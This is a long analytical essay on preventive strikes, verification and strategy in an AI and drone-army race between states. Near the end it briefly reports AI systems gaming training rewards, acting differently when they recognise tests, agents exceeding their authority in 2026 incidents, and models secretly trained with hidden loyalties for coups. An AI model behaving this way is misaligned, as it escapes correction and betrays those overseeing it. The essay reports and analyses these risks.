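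American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. American cameras had photographed the plant, but analysts thought it was not yet producing. A raid aimed only at suspected plutonium production would have left it untouched. Kennedy had feared that a nuclear-armed China would behave more aggressively, but an American president visited Beijing within eight years of the first test. The visit shows how poorly the government could predict the behavior of a nuclear-armed China, though it doesn't prove that restraint was the safer choice in 1964.

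### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak (also spelled Osiraq), a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The attack took less than two minutes, and no Israelis died. It became the standard example of a successful preventive strike. Bill Clinton later called it "a really good thing", as Fields notes in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*.

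Experts never agreed on how dangerous the reactor was. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, lists estimates of how much plutonium it could have made in a year: 1 kilogram according to the CIA, 2 according to the Iraqis, 4 according to the French and 8 according to the Israelis. If a bomb takes 5 kilograms, Iraq would have needed between seven months and five years to make enough for one. The estimates varied this much even though they concerned a single reactor, which foreigners had designed and French technicians visited daily.

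Reiter thinks the strike achieved little, because Iraq couldn't have used the reactor for a bomb without someone noticing. Producing enough plutonium would have taken about 1,200 movements of radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, in front of French technicians and with international inspectors visiting regularly. Once the effort was discovered, France would have cut off the fuel.

After the raid, Saddam Hussein released his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who later ran a secret weapons programme. Reiter reports that the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures may be unreliable, because the former Iraqi scientists he draws on contradict one another and critics have accused one of them of exaggerating. Iraq also stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was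 gone while the new work went on elsewhere.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes from new Iraqi sources that Iraq had no weapons programme before the attack and started one because of it. Reiter, however, reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. Both accounts can be true if Saddam wanted a bomb but hadn't yet organised a serious effort to get one, which is roughly how Fields describes the situation.

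Jeremy Tamsett makes the best case for the other side. He argues that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, a harder route, and points out that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* also concludes that the strike delayed Iraq but did not change Saddam's mind. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was slower. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumes the reactor could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate, and that unsolved problems in designing the weapon would have kept Iraq from having a bomb by 1991 even without the raid.

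The raid may well have delayed Iraq's nuclear programme, but outsiders could see much less of it afterwards. When American aircraft bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, the United States did not know about some of the most important ones. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an International Security policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer warns that a strike can drive a programme underground and give the outside world a false sense of security.

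### Iraq in 2003

After the 1991 war, inspectors found a much larger nuclear programme in Iraq than Western governments had suspected. Having missed so much, analysts were more inclined to assume the worst the next time. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Some of the evidence was that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes, supposedly for enriching uranium but in fact for rockets. Other evidence came from an informant codenamed Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile biological laboratories.

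UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections without finding stockpiles of banned weapons or a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway in March 2003. The American-led search team concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles. Saddam had contributed to the mistake by leaving some doubt about what weapons he had, partly to deter Iran.

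Better satellites wouldn't have solved this problem, because governments already convinced that Iraq was hiding weapons could take each empty building as evidence that the weapons were well hidden.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In a January 2012 paper, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the media implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a war with it. They also doubted that an attack would achieve much, because Iran had spread its programme over several sites, might have secret ones, and had enough trained people to rebuild. Israel and then the United States did attack in June 2025, but by then Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes twice in the previous year. That fits their theory that a state is more likely to attack a country it has already fought.

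The attacks badly damaged the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, but it is much less certain what happened to the uranium. International inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran kept it in containers that a lorry could carry. After the attacks, inspectors could no longer confirm where all of it was, and in November they still hadn't been able to check. The day before the Israeli attack, Iran had also announced a new enrichment site that inspectors had not yet visited. An early American intelligence report estimated that the attacks had delayed the programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years.

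Israel also killed at least nine nuclear scientists at the start of its attack. Countries have long targeted scientists in this way. Georgia Tech describes a dataset in which at least four countries captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national programmes. But a country that has trained nuclear engineers for decades has others who can replace those killed.

Eight months after the American bombing, the two countries attacked Iran again. Iran could still make drones after thousands of strikes in this second war. Both attackers had spent decades studying Iran, controlled much of its airspace and faced no nuclear retaliation. A state leading a drone race would probably have none of these advantages against a rival such as China or the United States.

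### How far AI resembles a nuclear programme

AI does have some physical bottlenecks, as nuclear weapons do. Few countries can make the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, and only a handful of factories can make the chips that advanced AI needs. Those chips also have to run in large data centres. Destroying a rival's chips could set it back until it replaced them, which might take years if other countries refused to sell it more.

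But the owner of an AI model, unlike the owner of uranium, can copy it in minutes. If an attacker destroys the data centre where a rival trained its best model, the rival can load a copy in another one. The attacker would also have more targets to hit. Israel had to hit one site in Iraq and one in Syria, but Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, puts the number of AI-related targets in the United States or China in the hundreds.

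The attacker would also have trouble deciding when to act. A first nuclear test is unmistakable, and the amount of enriched uranium a country has gives a rough idea of how close it is to a bomb. Mazarr argues that AI has no such threshold, and he doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war.

Civilian use makes a rival's military AI even harder to identify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), observe that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, while nuclear technology has visible facilities and a narrow range of uses. The same data center might run both a hospital's records and a drone army's planning software.

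### Data centres, power and chips

Large data centres are the most visible part of a country's AI holdings. Epoch AI tracks them with satellite images, building permits and company statements. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so analysts can estimate a building's power use by counting the cooling units outside it. A one-gigawatt site, which uses about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes, is very hard to hide.

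Even private groups can do some of this work. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the gas turbines at Elon Musk's data centre in Memphis, published thermal images taken from an aircraft. They showed 33 turbines giving off heat, although his company had applied for a permit for only 15. Nobody could fly such an aircraft over a Chinese military site, but satellites can also detect heat.

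Smaller sites are much harder to identify. When Epoch AI launched its database in late 2025, it estimated that the database covered only about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A hundred thousand chips of the type common in 2024 use about 140 megawatts, including cooling. If a government spread them over 14 sites, each would use about 10 megawatts, as many commercial data centres do. Training one model across separate sites is slower and more awkward, but Google has done it.

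Satellite pictures also can't show what the chips are doing. A building looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or running war games. Power use varies somewhat with the type of work, but an operator could run dummy calculations to mislead observers.

The chip trade leaves sales records, customs forms and invoices, which help outsiders estimate how much computing power a country has. Smuggling makes the estimates unreliable. CNAS researchers estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. American prosecutors have caught some smugglers, including a network accused in December 2025 of moving or trying to move $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, but nobody knows what share of the smuggling these cases represent.

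In a larger failure, the chipmaker TSMC made more than two million chip components for Huawei, which American rules barred it from supplying. Huawei had apparently ordered them through another company, so TSMC knew what it was making but not who it was for. The arrangement came to light in October 2024, after a Canadian firm took apart a Huawei product and found a component made by TSMC.

### Models, methods and unreleased systems

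A trained AI model takes up very little space. The largest model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released by early 2025 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At one byte each, they fit on a portable drive that costs about $100. A government could keep copies in fifty places, and no satellite would find the drives.

Storing a model is much easier than using it, though. Running one copy of this model takes a server with about eight powerful chips, and running a million copies takes vastly more. The number of chips a rival has therefore limits how much AI it could use at once, even if that number is a poor guide to how good the AI is. For commanding a drone army, one copy of an excellent model running on a few thousand chips might matter more than a million copies of a mediocre one.

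Methods are even harder to observe. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value after investors noticed R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek had released a week earlier. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many tests, and DeepSeek had apparently trained it with far less computing power than most people thought necessary.

DeepSeek had hidden surprisingly little. A month earlier, in December, it had published a paper about V3, the model on which it built R1, and anyone who read it then could have seen that the company was close to the leaders. DeepSeek reported that the main training run had used 2,048 chips for a total of 2.8 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. But that figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips, and outsiders' estimates of how many chips DeepSeek had still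 ranged from about 10,000 to 50,000.

The surprise was therefore mostly a failure to pay attention, which is encouraging because paying attention takes little effort. But the training run lasted less than two months and needed only about 3 megawatts, which would not stand out in a satellite picture. If DeepSeek had been a military laboratory that published nothing, outsiders might have learned of the model only when somebody used it.

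Secrecy about methods may not last. When OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users so that competitors couldn't copy it. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. A state might therefore miss a rival's breakthrough, or wrongly assume that its own was still secret.

Companies also use models internally before they release them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Suppose one country's public models trail another's by six months, but the first country holds each model back for seven months while the second releases its models at once. The first country is then a month ahead. Since January 2026 a California law has required large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries may help American officials,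 but officials learn nothing from them about Chinese laboratories.

Even a public model's military value is hard to assess. Its score on a mathematics test, for example, is weak evidence of how well it would command drones under jamming. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that current measurements of what it can do are imprecise. They worry that this uncertainty could cause a war in the way Fearon describes, with both sides expecting to win.

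### Drone software

Outsiders can often study a drone's hardware after it crashes. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence published details of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for targets by itself. Its Nvidia processor showed roughly how much computing the drone could do in flight.

Wreckage reveals less about software. Encryption or fire damage may make it unreadable, and even an intact copy shows only the version that drone carried, which may be out of date because an operator can update a whole fleet overnight. After an update, a drone that used to wait for a person's approval could choose its own targets without looking any different. Similarly, drones that flew separately in every exercise might coordinate for the first time in a war.

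A rival can count the drones in a depot without knowing what they can do. Before striking first, the attacker would need to know what software the defender's drones and interceptors would be running after the attack began, and the defender might not have written that software yet.

### What states hide and what they display

States also choose which capabilities to show their rivals. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long's work on Cold War submarine tracking showed how much the United States had kept secret, and their *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) examines this choice. Showing a capability in peacetime can deter a rival or win concessions. But some capabilities, such as a way to overcome the enemy's jamming, work only while they are secret.

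Green and Long argue that a state is more willing to reveal a military capability if it has other ways to achieve the same effect, and if its rival would struggle to develop a countermeasure. One of their Cold War cases is Canopy Wing, an American project to disrupt Soviet military communications in a war. The Americans kept it secret until a soldier sold documents about it to East German intelligence, after which the Warsaw Pact could start fixing the weaknesses it exploited.

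If this is right, a state with a drone army would be fairly happy to show how many drones it had. A rival that learned about 10 million drones would need years to build enough interceptors, and the number might frighten it into concessions. But the state would hide a method for fooling the rival's target-recognition software, because a rival that learned of it could fix the software with an update. An attacker would therefore probably know least about the parts of an AI-directed force that could surprise it most.

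A weaker state has reasons both to exaggerate its forces and to hide them. It wants a potential attacker to believe that it can retaliate, but not to know where the retaliatory force is. Saddam Hussein was an extreme case, because he was ambiguous about weapons he didn't have. An attacker who knows that rivals have reasons to exaggerate still can't dismiss everything they claim, because some of it may be true.

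Much of what outsiders now know about AI comes from companies that publish papers, release models and publicise their data centres to attract customers, investors and good researchers. If governments took over the most advanced projects, a lot of this information would probably disappear. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody could disable it in a first strike. This would make an attack less tempting, but it would also make it harder for a rival to see that America's AI was no threat.

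### What inspectors could verify

Inspection could reduce this secrecy somewhat if both sides allowed it. Researchers have proposed several methods since about 2023, and most focus on chips, because chips are physical, expensive and made in few places.

One proposal is to check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message from a trusted computer. The chip replies using a key that only it holds. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the computer. The owner could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away. This would help to catch smuggling if nobody could extract the key from the chip, but it wouldn't show what the chip is computing.

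In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check that too. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors could take a random sample of chips, examine their snapshots and repeat small parts of the run to see whether the record was accurate. If a state were using 1 per cent of its declared chips for forbidden training, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those chips.

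The sample can include only chips that inspectors know about. If they could account for 98 per cent of 10 million chips, the missing 200,000 would be enough for almost 100 clusters of the size DeepSeek used to train V3. As AI developers find ways to train good models with fewer chips, the number that inspectors can safely lose track of falls.

Verifying how a state uses a finished model is harder than verifying how it trained one. Inspectors might attach devices to a data centre's network cables to detect large training runs, which move much more data between chips than ordinary use does. These devices would miss a model running on a drone's on-board computer, which doesn't need a data centre. Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI recognisable through watermarks or separate hardware. That could work when states want their systems to be recognised, but a state preparing a surprise attack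 would leave the watermark out.

In a 2025 review of how states might verify AI agreements, Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent approaches, three based on chips or devices attached to them and three on people. They thought that together these could eventually give states real confidence about large-scale AI, but much of the equipment had yet to be built or tested against a state determined to cheat. As far as is publicly known, no state was using such equipment to inspect a rival's AI by late 2026. Vaynman and Volpe add that effective monitoring would expose military and economic secrets, so a state might refuse it even if it had nothing forbidden to hide.

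Only methods that rely on people, such as interviews and whistleblower protection, could reveal a model on a hidden drive or an unpublished idea. But governments have to decide whom to believe. In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected and told UN inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all its chemical weapons. Before the 2003 invasion, American officials cited his defection as evidence that Iraq was still hiding weapons.

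## What strategists conclude: race, deter, strike or agree

No state has fought over AGI, so strategists reason from the Cold War, theories about why states fight, and invented scenarios. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), considers two kinds of attack that AGI might provoke. A state could attack to stop a rival from getting AGI, or a state that already had it could attack to remain the only one.

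Researchers identified variables that make a preventive attack more or less tempting and applied them to three scenarios. They concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The risk is highest if leaders expect explosive economic growth, decisive military gains and lasting first-mover advantages.

It makes sense that the state in front would be the more dangerous one. Before AGI exists, nobody has seen what it can do, and a trailing state would be starting a war with a possibly stronger opponent. Once a state has AGI, it knows what its monopoly is worth and may have better weapons to defend it. The leader in the drone-army scenario is in this position.

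The three conditions are all expectations, and leaders can act on expectations that turn out to be wrong. A president who believed that a rival's factories would double every month might attack, even if doubling would really take 20 months. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants discussed what the United States should do if China might reach AGI first. Their views on how much the first country would gain affected how seriously they took options that would help American AI but could make a crisis less stable. This is only modest evidence that such beliefs would affect a president's decisions, because people in an exercise aren't risking a real war.

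In his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark infers from the RAND research that politicians can't prepare for powerful AI without understanding how powerful it might become, but that this understanding may make them more willing to start a war over it. Rendall and colleagues similarly think policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely but also makes governments careless about losing control of AI.

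### Racing to lead

*The Free World Must Prevail* (June 2024), from the essay series *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the best-known case for racing. He thinks the leaders in AI would multiply their robot factories, their growth might reach tens of per cent a year, and within a decade at most their economies would dwarf everyone else's. They could then build "billions of drones" and millions of missile interceptors. He fears that an authoritarian state with this power could make its rule permanent.

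He also argues that a lead makes AI safer. A country well ahead of its rivals could use some of its lead for safety, for example by slowing down for a few months to make sure it can control its systems. A country that is barely ahead would risk being overtaken if it did this. With a large lead, the United States could also negotiate international safety rules from a strong position.

Aschenbrenner's economic claim depends on what other countries do. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent, the first is about ten times as large after a decade. But if the second automates two years after the first and then grows just as fast, the first is only about 1.6 times as large. A lead in AI would therefore bring the dominance he describes only if the leader could hold its rivals back for years. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum,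 2025) treats slowing down competitors as part of racing.

Rendall and colleagues question two of Aschenbrenner's other assumptions. He seems to expect that the United States could build superintelligence without China attacking first, and could then intimidate China into accepting its rules or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. He also assumes that Washington would use its lead to work on safety, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares much whether superintelligent AI would do what people intend.

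These are good objections to his plan, but they don't remove the main reason to race, which is that the other side might win. American restraint would do little to reassure someone who thinks China will build superintelligence anyway.

### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterring every state from seeking AI dominance, an approach it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If a state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state would expect this, none would try. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

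The sabotage could escalate in steps. A rival would start with spying, and might then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power or cooling with malware and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in roughly this situation, because an AI project is much easier to disrupt than to protect. They recommend that governments make the steps clear to one another in advance and build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

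The proposal has the advantage that it doesn't require trust. A government that doubts every promise its rival makes can still believe that the rival would wreck a project that threatened its survival. The proposal also gives the trailing state an option other than war or surrender.

RAND researchers have been the most prominent critics of MAIM. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assessed the proposal soon after its publication, and Mazarr later restated the paper's objections. He doubts that either superpower could hit enough targets or know when to attack. He also argues that the threat of sabotage could push states to race faster, because a state that reached superintelligence before the sabotage began might be able to prevent it. Each side would then have a reason to hurry and to hide how close it was, and they would watch each other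 so anxiously that a misreading could start a war.

Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would depend on both sides being ready to strike first. The difference matters because a nuclear power can wait until it has been attacked before retaliating, but a state that relies on MAIM has to act on a forecast.

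Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers. Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja say these critics mistake self-defence for aggression. They argue that a state seeking total dominance is the one being coercive, and that its rivals may use proportionate means to keep some balance of power. This is a reasonable answer to the moral objection, but it doesn't help a government decide whether a particular data centre is part of a bid for dominance.

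The best candidate for a threshold for attacking is the point at which AI takes over AI research from people. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this point especially dangerous because progress could then speed up sharply. But a laboratory hands over its research gradually, so a state whose spies reported that AI did 60 per cent of the work one month and 65 per cent the next wouldn't know when to attack.

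MAIM would also be less effective against a drone army that already existed. Sabotage can interrupt a model's training, but once training is finished, the state can copy the model to other sites. The rival would then have to disable factories and drones as well, which would be very hard to distinguish from an ordinary war.

Open support for military strikes on AI projects is less common. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban on training very powerful AI. The ban would also apply to the countries carrying out the strikes. Neither he nor Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that a country leading in AI attack its rivals to make its lead permanent.

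### Refusing to race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is bad even for the likely winner. For the sake of argument, they at first accept most of what its supporters believe, including that AGI could come soon and could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. They then list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- AI with the wrong goals seizes power.
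- People misuse AI that does what they want.
- States fight a preventive war.
- Many smaller disruptions add up to a collapse.
- People gradually hand over so much to AI that they lose control of their institutions.

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to consider the others. If each had, for illustration, an independent 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent. The dangers may not be fully independent, however, since a rushed project could cause several at once.

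They also examine the usual argument that each state should race no matter what the other does. In their version of the game, each state's scores only rank the outcomes. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then always the better choice for each state, although both would be better off if neither raced.

The result changes if racing is dangerous enough. As in Tan's model, a state may then do better to hold back unless its rival is likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. They also think a state can influence its opponent's choice through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence.

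A government that considers AI fairly safe will still want to race. So the disagreement is largely about how dangerous AI is, a question game theory can't settle.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that two nuclear powers would fight over data centres. It is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop a rival from doing something that looks harmless, and nobody knows whether cyberattacks would be enough. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry that the AI race could make the existing dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

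*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their interview with Luisa Rodriguez, gives another reason for calm. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that armed forces take much longer to absorb a new technology than researchers take to invent it. Even if AI improved very quickly, officers would have to test it and change their plans before a leader could stake the country's survival on it. They also say that ethical and political constraints held the United States back while it was the only nuclear power. That is partly right, but Truman's government also doubted that it could win quickly, and a leader with a drone army might not have that doubt.

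### Whether China is racing

The case for restraint is much stronger if China isn't racing. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches the politics of AI, as saying that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an obvious interest in it. The United States has also been inconsistent, allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

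According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese officials' views say they expect a gradual competition and don't see themselves approaching a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. Chinese experts consider spreading AI through the economy as important as having the best model, and think that freely available Chinese models could gain long-term influence abroad. AI Frontiers disagrees and says Americans should assume that Chinese analysts understand the strategic importance of superintelligence as well as Americans do. Assuming this may be prudent for planning, but it isn't evidence of what Chinese leaders think.

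Chinese military writing is less relaxed about AI than China's economic policy. The country's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Chen Hanghui, a Chinese army researcher, had already written that a battlefield "singularity" was coming, when combat would move too fast for humans to keep up. Chen's article shows that some Chinese strategists have been thinking about AI command for about a decade, though one officer's view doesn't set policy.

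In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China urged countries, especially the major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage. China may be sincere, but it would also benefit if the United States gave up its lead. The paper alone is weak evidence of China's intentions, because a government planning to race ahead in secret would also have reason to publish it.

### Riding out a rival's lead

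RAND researchers have also suggested that the United States prepare for a future in which it may not win the AI race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that it make its AI industry hard to disable and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid a disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

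The idea draws on the developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable. In the 1950s, each superpower worried that a surprise attack could destroy its bombers on the ground. Submarines and hardened silos made it much harder to wipe out a country's nuclear weapons this way, so neither side had to launch at the first sign of trouble. AI might have similar protection if a country had spare data centres, backup power and copies of its models in several places. The country would also need large stocks of interceptors and concrete shelters for its aircraft to defend against drones.

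Mazarr proposes something similar, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would try to stay close to the other in AI while making its own society harder to disrupt. He doesn't expect the promises to achieve much by themselves, since the two governments trust each other so little.

He is confident because he believes superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. AI might become superb at writing software years before it could speed up biology or manufacturing, so neither side would face an opponent that was suddenly better at everything. He also thinks many advantages would take years to turn into real power, because somebody still has to test the discoveries and make the products.

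How well a country could withstand a rival's lead depends mostly on how fast the rival could build. If output doubles every 20 months, a rival with a two-year lead has 2.3 times as many drones, and good defences might hold them off. If output doubled every month, the same lead would mean almost 17 million times as many, and no stock of interceptors would be large enough. The growth models make the first case far more plausible in the early years of automation. Nuclear weapons could also protect a country losing the drone race, as long as its submarines remained hidden.

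Resilience is useful even if AGI never arrives, because shelters and interceptors also work against today's drones. But it would be expensive, and politicians may find it easier to get money to win a race than to survive losing it. A rival might also suspect that a country making itself so hard to attack was preparing to attack.

### Who gains from AI drones

If AI drones favour weak states, the leading state would find it much harder to stay ahead. So far, cheap drones have mostly helped the weaker side, as in Ukraine's defence against Russia and Iran's attacks on its richer neighbours. The essay *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* argues that this could change. A drone running a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude, could plan and carry out a whole mission, including choosing the target. One person might direct a swarm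 of such drones in ordinary language.

The essay argues that an LLM on a drone is only as good as the information it receives, and that only the United States and China can collect enough, although small LLMs are cheap enough for weak states too. The United States has satellites, F-35 jets and intelligence agencies, and by 2024 its Maven system was receiving 179 live feeds. In a simplified account of the first strikes on Iran in 2026, information left the country, Maven processed it, and an order went back to a weapon. This process might have taken hours. Drones already waiting overhead with their own LLMs could complete it in minutes, leaving little time for the enemy to fire back or for a person to check the target.

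Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at CNAS, has put more emphasis on how widely the technology spreads. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, he concluded from what hobbyists could already do that simple autonomous weapons would be within many people's reach. In his 2024 CNAS report on computing, he wrote that the best models were becoming so expensive to train that only a few organisations could afford them, while matching any given level of performance became cheaper every year. A small country might therefore get today's best AI in a few years, but by then the leaders would have something better.

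The essay's argument about information is fairly strong for long-range attacks, but weaker near a front line, where every drone carries a camera. Ukraine has far more recent footage of drone combat than the United States does, and target-recognition software needs that footage. Small states can also buy satellite pictures or get intelligence from an ally, though the ally can stop sharing it. In March 2025 the United States paused its intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week, which showed how much a drone force can depend on another country's satellites.

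Simple drone guidance will probably keep spreading, while the ability to direct millions of drones across a continent stays with a few rich states. A weaker country could then be unable to attack the leading state at home but still inflict heavy enough losses on an invading force to prevent an easy conquest.

### The danger to the leader itself

A government that won the race would still have to keep control of its own army. People who try to seize power usually need soldiers to cooperate, but someone with a drone army that obeyed only them would not. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government in Moscow, but members of an elite KGB unit were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

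Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several routes to such a takeover in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought. A head of state could openly commission AI systems loyal to him personally. A developer could secretly train a model to serve someone other than its official owner, and the military might then install it without knowing this. A small group could also keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan against everyone else. They recommend that several institutions share access to the most capable systems and that independent experts check them for hidden loyalties.

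Rendall and colleagues raise the same problem with the argument for racing. An American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator inside the United States, so racing to escape a foreign tyranny could still lead to tyranny at home.

Checks on the commander can also weaken the force. If a court could switch off 10 million drones, an enemy would try to steal or imitate the signal. If two officials had to approve every large attack, an enemy could try to kill one of them first. A government could reduce these risks with backup officials and well-protected codes, but in a race it would be tempted to leave the checks for later. Secrecy would make this worse, because legislators and judges can't supervise a force they don't know about.

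The drones might also not obey anyone reliably. Developers train AI partly by rewarding behaviour they want, and Rendall and colleagues explain that a system can learn unintended ways to get the reward. It can also behave well in training but differently in a new situation. The most advanced systems often recognise tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response, so even a long series of successful tests might not show what a drone army would do in a war. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents exceeded the authority their developers had given them.

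Even small error rates matter at this scale. If each of 10 million drones had a one-in-a-million chance per day of attacking something it shouldn't, there would be about ten such attacks a day. A shared fault could be far worse, because drones running the same software might all make the same mistake at once, which large numbers of human soldiers rarely do.

Experts disagree about how likely AI is to seek power for itself. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Hadshar reviewed the evidence the same year and concluded that nobody could be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large threat to human survival or that it posed none. Militaries have reason to worry about ordinary disobedience whether or not AI seeks power, because a drone that misunderstands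 an order can also start a war.

### Agreements as they stand in December 2026

The main argument for an agreement is that both superpowers would suffer if either lost control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues therefore think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if broader proposals fail, because whoever built superintelligence first would then know more about how to make it safe. They are less hopeful about limits on AI development, because these would require intrusive monitoring and better methods may eventually let developers build superintelligence with widely available hardware. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, contributors also consider traditional arms control poorly suited to AGI.

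In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is a short political statement with no inspections, and it doesn't cover conventional drones.

After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI, and Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. Washington calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was planned for November. An incident channel could help if, for example, a faulty drone crossed a border and one side had to convince the other that it wasn't an attack, but it wouldn't limit how many drones either side could build.

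Many more countries have discussed autonomous weapons, in talks held since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Many governments want to ban autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and to regulate the rest. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so one government can block a new protocol.

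Most states have backed UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, but the countries most likely to build a drone army are less enthusiastic. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed one by 166 votes to 3, with Russia voting against. In November 2025 a committee of the Assembly backed another by 156 votes to 5, and both Russia and the United States voted against it.

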